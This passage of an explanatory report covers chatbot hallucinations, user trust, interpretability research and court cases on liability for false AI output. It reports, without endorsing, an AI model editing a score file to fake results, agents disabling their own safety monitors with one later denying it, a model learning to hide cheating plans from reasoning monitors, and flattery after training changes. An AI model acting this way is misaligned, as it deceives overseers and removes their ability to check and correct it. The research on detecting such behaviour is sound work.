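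Trent Cash, the study's lead author, still recommends asking a chatbot how confident it is about important questions, because low confidence is a good reason not to trust the answer. Results from a Chinese nursing exam support this advice but also show its limits. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, four models answered 237 questions each and rated their confidence. The published counts, added together, give this comparison:

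| Model's stated confidence | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or higher | 920 | 206 (22%) |
| Below 8 | 28 | 18 (64%) |

Answers that the models gave with lower confidence were about three times as likely to be wrong. But the models gave lower ratings so rarely that a user who checked only those answers would have caught just 18 of the 224 errors.

Training may improve this. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models' stated confidence better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tested whether models could use their own confidence in a task, without relying on their self-reports. It found increasingly strong evidence of this ability in leading models released since early 2024. The chatbots in the nursing and trivia tests are old by current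 standards, so the exact figures from those tests shouldn't be applied to today's models.

### Do people trust chatbots too much?

Surveys seem to contradict the idea that people overtrust chatbots. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About six in ten weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years. Many of those who didn't use chatbots said one reason was that chatbots might be inaccurate.

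Even so, chatbot use is rising. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 49% of adults have used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew also changed the wording of the question. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, so AI-written answers reach some people who never open a chatbot. About three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said the opposite. Because only about half of adults use chatbots, those three in ten amount to roughly six in ten users.

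Questions about health information come closer to measuring doubts about a particular answer than questions about the AI industry or its effect on society do. Healthcare Dive reports from another Pew survey, published in April 2026, that only 18% of people who get health information from chatbots rated it extremely or very accurate. The figure for information from doctors and other health providers was 65%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. Yet Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 adults, nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful.

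These answers are compatible. Someone who calls the information "somewhat accurate" isn't among the 18%, but may well find it helpful. DHInsights reports that in a separate survey by West Health and Gallup, 4% strongly trusted health advice from AI and another 29% somewhat trusted it. People can also think that chatbots are often wrong and still accept each answer they get. For example, a user who believed that one answer in five was false, but found every individual answer plausible, would have a realistic view of the chatbot and still accept all the false answers.

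This is roughly what the interview studies found. Seymour's participants knew about hallucinations and said they would check anything with real consequences, but in practice citations were usually enough to satisfy them. One asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and approved of a link that seemed to come from the British health service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe Sage & Thyme, a training course on how to talk to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but began to have doubts.

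CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* describes the same habit among people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly and follow the news. Most took links as proof of accuracy, and few opened them every time. One saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Lawyers who filed invented cases also hadn't opened the decisions they cited, although the stakes were much higher for them.

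When CNTI's interviewees checked an answer, they usually did so because it contradicted something they believed or because a mistake would have serious consequences. Checking when the stakes are high is sensible, but checking only answers that contradict a belief misses errors that confirm a mistaken one. Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting something inaccurate from a chatbot, but few could describe an example, and the experience hadn't discouraged them from using chatbots. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people become more cautious after encountering deceptive information, but trust ChatGPT more once they see advantages in using it.

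A chatbot's apologies may even encourage people to keep using it. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 students in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of any type of completed task. The sample is small, and students who challenge the chatbot often enough to get apologies may be the most committed users anyway.

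On balance, these studies suggest that most people don't say they have great confidence in chatbots, but are poor at spotting wrong answers and often don't check when they could. This is narrower than the claim that people trust chatbots too much. The evidence on checking comes from small groups of willing users, so it can't show how often the public checks answers.

Some of the checks people choose are also weak. The most common method among CNTI's interviewees was to compare two chatbots' answers. This can reveal a random guess, since two models are unlikely to invent the same birthday. But in the trivia study by Cash and colleagues, most pairs of chatbots tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.82. Seymour's participants usually turned to a search engine, which may return the same pages the chatbot used. Opening those pages can expose a misreading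 by the chatbot, but not a mistake in the pages themselves.

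## How well do developers understand their own models?

Developers understand their chatbots far better than most users do, and they can read every number inside a model. Yet Anthropic says it doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do, and OpenAI and Google have made similar statements.

### What developers know

As Lin notes, the technical literature documents the basic parts of a language model well, and a company knows much more about its own product than it publishes. The company chose the training text, the rewards and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers and the operations each one performs. It also controls the software around the model, such as hidden instructions, search tools and filters, which can make two products with the same base model behave quite differently.

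| What the developer has | What this shows | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and code | Every operation the model performs | What the operations achieve together |
| Weights | The exact probability of each token | Why the weights give that probability |
| Training text and rewards | Which facts the model could have learned, and which replies earned rewards | What the model actually learned |
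| Test results | How often the model is wrong on the tested questions | How it will behave on very different ones |

DeepSeek's model gave a date for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the user had asked for one only if it knew. Searching the training text and counting similar mistakes wouldn't identify the learned computation that led the model to answer.

### The argument in the developers' own words

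Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument that developers don't understand their models. It has four steps:

1. Nobody writes a model's behaviour directly. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. With a language model, people write the training program, and training produces the behaviour.
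2. People can't read the result. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Nothing in training favours an arrangement that humans would find clear.
3. Developers therefore can't say precisely why a model chose one word over another, or why a usually accurate model made a particular mistake.
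4. Because they can't see the mechanism, they can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the soil and the trellis, but not the exact shape of the branches.

Anthropic had made the same case a month earlier, writing that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training similarly: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) calls the internal decision-making of language models "largely opaque" and adds that this can make it hard to find exactly why a system misbehaves.

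All these statements accompany or promote interpretability research, whose supporters have a reason to stress how much remains unexplained. Amodei also hopes that interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage. But companies don't usually gain by admitting that they can't explain their own products, and three competitors describe the problem in much the same way.

It is hard to dispute that training produces a model's behaviour, or that people can't make sense of the raw weights. Whether developers can explain a particular answer depends on how good their tools are, and the tools are improving. The weakest inference is that developers who can't explain a model's behaviour can't predict it either, because they can learn a great deal about how it will behave by testing it.

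### How much have researchers explained?

According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts, or "features", in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, it had found at most about 3% of them. The billion is only an estimate, however, and a list of concepts doesn't show how a model uses them to reach an answer.

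Circuits come closer to showing this. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they say this share is hard to measure precisely. It isn't the share of the model they understand, because even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. It also depends on which prompts they tried, and many of those were short and simple.

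The design of the method explains much of the gap. The researchers trained a substitute made of 30 million features that approximately reproduces what the neurons do. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes how they follow a computation through this "replacement model". They draw a graph of the active features, with arrows showing how strongly one feature influences another, and remove the parts that contribute little. They then group related features by hand and test the simplified graph by turning features up or down in the real model.

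Each of these stages loses information. The substitute doesn't match the original exactly, so the graph needs "error nodes" to make up the difference, which nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as given. Finally, sorting the features into groups requires personal judgement.

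When the method works, it can give a detailed account. In one test, researchers described to Claude a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease, which the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

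This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate diagnosis and didn't simply match symptoms to other symptoms. But the example was a textbook case, and in a similar one about heart disease the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

Explanations of this kind also take a lot of work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, while a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is quite likely to miss computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe.

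OpenAI has tried training models that are easier to interpret from the start. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI forced most of the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers isolated a small circuit that detects the opening mark, classifies it as single or double, and copies that type to the end. The circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed at it when the researchers removed the circuit.

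That explanation is nearly complete, but the behaviour is very simple. OpenAI could only partly explain how its models do slightly harder tasks, such as tracking what type of data a variable holds. These experimental models are much smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of them remain unexplained. Setting more weights to zero makes a model of a given size easier to interpret but also less capable.

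Google DeepMind has released tools for studying its open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. To build the tools, it had to train more than a trillion parameters. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025), Yonatan Belinkov argues that after 40 years of research, interpretability methods still focus on simple tasks and small models.

### Progress in 2026

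Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 describe a model's internal activity in ordinary words. The first, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, uses two extra copies of the model. One copy receives the list of numbers from some point inside the original model and writes an explanation of it. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, because an explanation that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the same information.

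The researchers tested this on a version of Claude that colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. With the new method, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor that had only other tools. The auditor with the new method still failed at least 85% of the time, and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

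The explanations can also be false. Some include hallucinated details, such as a white jacket, that aren't in the text the model was processing. A researcher can catch these errors by rereading the text, but false statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them in other ways. The method also takes too much computation to run on every token of a long conversation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each one it examines.

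Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the other method, the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of single words. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the mathematics. The researchers calculated how a small change to the numbers at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, to separate what a pattern generally makes the model likely to write from how one prompt happens to use it. If h is the list of numbers at a layer and J is the table of average effects, then:

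token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's own table for converting its final numbers into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are those that the current activity most pushes the model toward writing, now or later.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the model was using the pattern to work out its answer.

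Anthropic calls these patterns the J-space. It makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers removed its contents, the model still wrote fluently and was about as good as before at finding facts in passages, but its success on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open model, so the evidence for those findings doesn't come only from Anthropic.

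The lens has detected one kind of fabrication. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded the score. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in the J-space. If such signals prove reliable, they could help developers distinguish falsified figures from ordinary hallucinations, which may look the same in the output.

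The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. The researchers also don't know what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

Neither method provides an updated figure for the quarter of prompts from 2025. Both make it much easier to see which concepts are active, but this isn't the same as following every step from a question to its answer. In his essay, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In May 2026, the success rate on a planted problem was at most 15%, still far short of that goal.

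### Behaviour that surprised its makers

Researchers at Anthropic set out to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes. They gave it a line ending in "grab it" and expected it to write most of the next line before choosing a rhyme. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. The model ended the line with "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed that word's features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

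Experts who knew exactly how the model produces text had therefore been wrong about whether it plans ahead. This supports the claim that knowing how a model was trained doesn't tell its developers what it has learned. However, the researchers found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes doesn't plan or because their tools missed it.

Other surprises come from changes to training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. The company later said that the update had done well in standard tests and a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. None of the release checks specifically tested for flattery. OpenAI believed that several changes, including a new reward based on users'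 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

Developers can sometimes trace strange behaviour to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in other languages. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data that caused it.

OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for an incident in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, the company disclosed that agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks without human involvement, had weakened its systems for detecting misbehaviour. One of the agents later denied it. The models might have taken their instructions too far, or they might be inclined to avoid being monitored.

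What OpenAI should do next depends on whether the agents were overzealous or have a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might be enough to correct excessive zeal, but a tendency to evade monitoring could appear in many other tasks. Even a complete record of the agents' actions might not be enough to tell which explanation is right, because both could fit the same actions.

Ordinary software also surprises its developers, but when they find a bug, they can usually trace it to code that somebody wrote and see what that code does wrong. With a language model, they can trace every multiplication and still not know what the calculation was for.

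### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

When a developer asks a model how it reached an answer, the explanation may be wrong even if the answer is right. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Its internal activity showed a different method. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits and worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

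The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations people wrote in its training text. None of those describes how a neural network adds numbers internally, so its method of adding developed during training without an example to copy.

The same table-like features also help the model write academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they helped it predict the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. A reader would naturally mistake this arithmetic for memory of the article. A model can also use it to give an invented article a year that fits its volume number, which may be one reason fabricated references look so convincing.

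A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. Anthropic found that when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched its internal activity. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The backwards reasoning is stronger evidence than the missing calculation, because the researchers could see it happening, whereas their tools capture only part of what the model does and could have missed a calculation.

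However, a model's reports about itself are sometimes right. In the research on the J-space, Anthropic asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space before Claude answered "soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby, which shows that its report depended on what was in the J-space.

Another experiment shows how such reports can fail. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French when asked, but continued it in fluent Spanish. It used different information to describe the text than to continue it. More than nine-tenths of Claude's internal activity is outside the J-space, and Claude is less able to report on that part.

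Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In March 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment that penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The penalty didn't stop most of the cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions. Anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. OpenAI finds written reasoning useful for detecting behaviour such as deception but warns that relying on it completely is a "brittle strategy".

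The same caution applies when a user points out a false citation and asks the chatbot what went wrong. A reply such as "I confused two similar cases" might be true, but the model generates it the same way as the original answer, and it is not a record of what happened inside the model.

### How well does the argument stand up?

Researchers understand some of the reasons models hallucinate. The statistical theory of pretraining shows why a base model must make some errors, and experiments show how rewards can encourage guessing. This knowledge lets developers anticipate more errors about obscure facts and helps them choose better rewards.

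But it describes large groups of answers, not individual ones. Amodei accepts the distinction in a footnote, which lists snowflakes, economies and the development of the human brain among things people understand in principle but not in detail. So the objection disproves the claim that developers have no idea why models make things up, but not the claim that they often can't explain a specific case.

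People have long used technologies without knowing how they work, so Amodei exaggerates when he calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists didn't discover the main way it relieves pain until the 1970s. Doctors could still prescribe it because they had seen its effects in many patients.

Testing can do the same for language models, up to a point. But each new version of a model is a different system that may need new tests, whereas aspirin is the same molecule in every tablet. People also use chatbots for tasks that nobody thought to test.

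Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) offer direct evidence in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can predict what a system will do without knowing how it works internally. They point out that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding its cooling cycle. They argue that people can predict an algorithm's behaviour if they recognise the concept it uses, the concept forms a single idea, and they would apply it the same way the algorithm does.

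To test this, they had 1,250 people predict how 25 algorithms would rank social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts in the order one algorithm had chosen, with no explanation of how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants did best when the algorithm met all three conditions, even if it used a large language model. When it failed any of them, their predictions were close to random, even for algorithms that did little more than count certain words.

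This is good evidence against the final step of Amodei's argument, at least as a general rule, since people predicted some very complex systems well without seeing inside them. However, the participants were ranking posts, a much narrower task than answering any question a user might ask. The third condition also suggests why hallucinations are so hard to predict. People can guess how a model will classify a political post because they would probably classify it the same way, but they have no similar guide to its stranger mistakes. Belinkov gives the example of models that can do arithmetic but say half a decade is 2.5 years.

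Another objection is that "nobody understands these models" can become an excuse for poor engineering. OpenAI didn't need to understand GPT-4o's circuits to test it for flattery before release. Explaining why the agents acted as they did in the October incident requires understanding the models, but deciding whether an agent should be able to weaken its own monitoring is ordinary system design. CNA reports that OpenAI found a gap in its oversight. A company can also measure how often its chatbot invents citations, stop rewarding guesses, and check that a cited case exists without doing interpretability research.

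"Full understanding" is also too high a standard, since no engineer understands every part of a large operating system either. Language models differ from other large software in that developers often can't explain even one short answer after studying it closely.

Developers know how they built their models and can explain many general patterns in the errors. But they can't yet identify the learned computation that produced most individual answers, and they can't reliably predict from good test results what a model will do in very different conditions. Better tools could change this. A good test would be whether researchers can explain most of a random sample of a leading model's answers to real users, including long answers, and not only answers to prompts the researchers chose.

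## What are users told about errors, and who is responsible for them?

Developers can rarely explain why a model gave a particular wrong answer, but they measure how often their models are wrong and publish some of the results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gave error rates on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. The reasoning version made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its replies, and the faster version did so in 11.6%. ChatGPT users see only a line near the text box warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that important information needs checking.

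Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than its predecessor when working without tools. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave less detail. It listed hallucinations among the general limitations of such models and gave a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, but no separate figure for wrong answers.

Claude and Gemini carry much the same notice as ChatGPT, so the notices can't help anyone choose between the three chatbots. OpenAI's terms of use are blunter than its notice. According to clauses quoted by AEI, an American think tank, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" and must not rely on it as their only source of facts.

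The advertising gives a different impression from the small print. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Google, which now puts an AI-written summary called an AI Overview above many search results, describes its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information". A company can defend both the advertising and the small print, but a user who reads both still doesn't know which questions the system gets wrong.

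Companies disclose even less about errors after release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 points of disclosure. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed the questions, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. The index measures openness in general, so a low score doesn't mean that a company hides its error rates. But the lack of information about how people use the models matters here, because only the company can study its users' conversations in bulk.

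### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have readily held lawyers responsible for false citations in their filings. The Louisiana lawyer who asked Claude to correct its fabricated quotations had to pay $1,000 and, The Straits Times reports, take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. Judge Jerry Edwards wrote in his May 2026 order that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

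The case didn't depend on that sentence, although it has attracted a lot of attention. The longer extract in Reason's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) shows that the lawyer already knew the risks from Claude's first draft. The judge relied on Rule 11 of the federal court rules, which requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite. That duty is much older than chatbots and would also apply to a brief written by a trainee.

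A lawyer in a Mississippi case testified in January 2026 that she hadn't known AI could invent sources, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case*. Two months after apologising to the court, she filed more hallucinated material in a different court. Judge Sharion Aycock rejected the excuse in June, fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from the court for two years. In July a federal court in Tacoma penalised another lawyer over dozens of inaccurate citations, and NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) likewise concludes that not understanding the technology is no defence. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May to require that filings verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library.

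The leading English case is Ayinde v Haringey, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank. In Al-Haroun, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check such research, whoever did it. It also said that the profession's existing written guidance on AI was not enough on its own. Lee stresses this part of the ruling, in which the court called for leadership, training and regulation as well as individual care.

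Being strict with lawyers is reasonable because they are paid to know the law, have access to legal databases, and can look up a case in minutes. The argument is weaker for people who represent themselves, who account for most of the American cases and may have no legal database. They are still responsible for what they file, but a warning to "check important information" is of little use to them if they don't know how.

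### Companies that use a chatbot to serve customers

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

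Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another.

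The decision doesn't bind other courts. The error also may not have been a hallucination in the modern sense, because Moffatt asked the question before ChatGPT's public release and the tribunal had no evidence about how the airline's chatbot worked. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, since it implies that a company liable for a wrong statement on an ordinary web page is also liable when software writes the statement.

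### Defamation suits against developers

Developers have a better defence when the person who asked the question was not the person the answer was about, and had good reason to doubt it. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

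Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three independent grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damages he could recover. OpenAI's warnings supported the first ground, as did other facts described in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog: Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and he found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

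Walters' lawyer argued that OpenAI was at fault because a prudent person would not release a system that makes up statements about people. According to ABA Journal, Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. That reasoning fits a newspaper, which can't predict its next error, better than a developer, which may know in advance how often its system gets particular kinds of question wrong. Cason also relied on testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters offered no evidence to the contrary, so the ruling is a poor guide to what a better-prepared claimant could prove.

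The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot in 2025, but the two sides settled that August, so no court decided who was responsible. Most of the later suits concern Google, which has tried to use the Walters ruling in its defence.

James Keene, a former prison informant for the FBI whose story became a television series, sued Google. He alleges that in 2025 AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia page that contains no such claim. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued ordinary users would not believe an AI Overview conveyed facts, because of its disclaimers.

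On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the suit to continue over three of the four summaries Keene complained of. In the ruling, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Durkin distinguished a journalist who deliberately uses a chatbot, and gets repeated signs that the answer is unreliable, from someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google and "is seeking factual information, not AI work product". In his view, linking to an accurate source made the false statement worse rather than curing it, because a citation suggests that the summary merely repeats the source.

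Durkin did not decide whether a disclaimer would protect Google, because the two sides disagree about whether one appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements continued until late September 2026, about 16 months after he first reported them. Google had not responded by the next day, when Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) described the filing.

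Starbuck is also suing Google, over 22 statements that include an invented criminal record. In July, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google again pointed to its warnings, but the judge had no evidence of their wording or who saw them, and postponed the question until the parties have exchanged evidence. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A model's errors alone can't establish what those people knew, so Starbuck relies partly on two letters that reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared, although the court has not seen what was in them.

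His other evidence includes output from Google's AI. He alleges that it generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted both statements for now, because at this stage a Delaware court considers only whether a claim could possibly succeed. They are very weak evidence, since a chatbot can make up statements about itself as easily as it can make up a court case.

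Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the most promising claim. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract as a result. Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company doesn't seem to be a public figure and can point to specific losses. The last reported ruling, in January 2026, settled only which court should hear the case. A federal judge returned it to the Minnesota state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

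### European courts and regulators

A regional court in Munich has gone further than the American courts and held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. Two publishers sued after AI Overviews linked them to subscription traps and other scams. The summaries appeared in searches for one company's name with the German word for "fraud scheme". On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

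PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the court's reasoning. German law protects search engines from some liability because people need them to find anything online, but the judges thought nobody needs an AI summary in the same way. Google alone controls how the summaries are written. Some of the claims appeared in none of the linked pages, so the publishers had no other website to sue, and treating Google only as an intermediary could have left nobody liable.

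Google replied that the summaries carried an AI label and that readers could follow the links. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google also said people know not to trust AI blindly. The court was not persuaded, because nothing in the text suggested that it was unreliable. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that the judges also said the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them all. The order is preliminary, and Google announced in June that it would appeal.

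People can also seek corrections under European data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this law twice against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could block certain information about the person but could not correct the date. This difficulty is predictable because a model's weights contain no separate entry for an engineer to edit.

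The second complaint, in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. The story was made up, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, so a neighbour could easily have believed it. noyb argued that a company can't meet its duty of accuracy by adding a small notice that the information may be false.

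These complaints have moved slowly. The Austrian regulator passed the first to its Irish counterpart in September 2024, and the case was still open when noyb filed the second six months later. OpenAI had meanwhile added web search to ChatGPT, which then stopped repeating the story about Holmen, but noyb objected that the false data might remain inside the model.

### How much can a warning do?

There is a good case for making users check answers, because they know what they want an answer for and how much harm a mistake would do. A developer can't verify millions of replies about people and events it has never heard of. If every error led to liability, companies might stop their chatbots from answering questions about living people. AEI adds that the Walters ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults, since OpenAI's openness helped it win.

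But under the ruling, a company benefits from having a warning, and a vague one may be enough. "It can make mistakes" applies equally to a model that is wrong roughly 2% of the time and one that is wrong roughly 22% of the time. Developers have test results by subject and could tell users, for example, that answers about dates in the lives of little-known people are much less reliable than answers about grammar. They could also attach a warning to the answers their software rates as doubtful.

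Even a perfect warning reaches only the person who reads the answer. In the legal sanctions cases, that was the lawyer who then filed it, but in the defamation cases the person harmed is someone else, who could not have protected himself by double-checking. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleges that a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after an AI Overview called him a convicted sex offender. He is seeking at least C$1.5 million from Google in an Ontario court. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that Google's help pages mention possible mistakes. A Utah man named Murray makes a similar allegation in a suit that reached federal court in May 2026. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026), he says that people refused to believe his denials because they had seen the accusation on Google.

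The argument for holding developers responsible is strongest once somebody has reported a specific falsehood, because the company then knows about that error and not only that its model sometimes errs. It may be unable to remove the error from the weights, but it can block the claim or stop showing summaries for the name involved. Where an AI Overview cites a page, Google can also have software check whether the page supports the statement, which would catch some fabricated claims before anyone reads them. Users can make the same check by opening the link, but each would have to do it separately.

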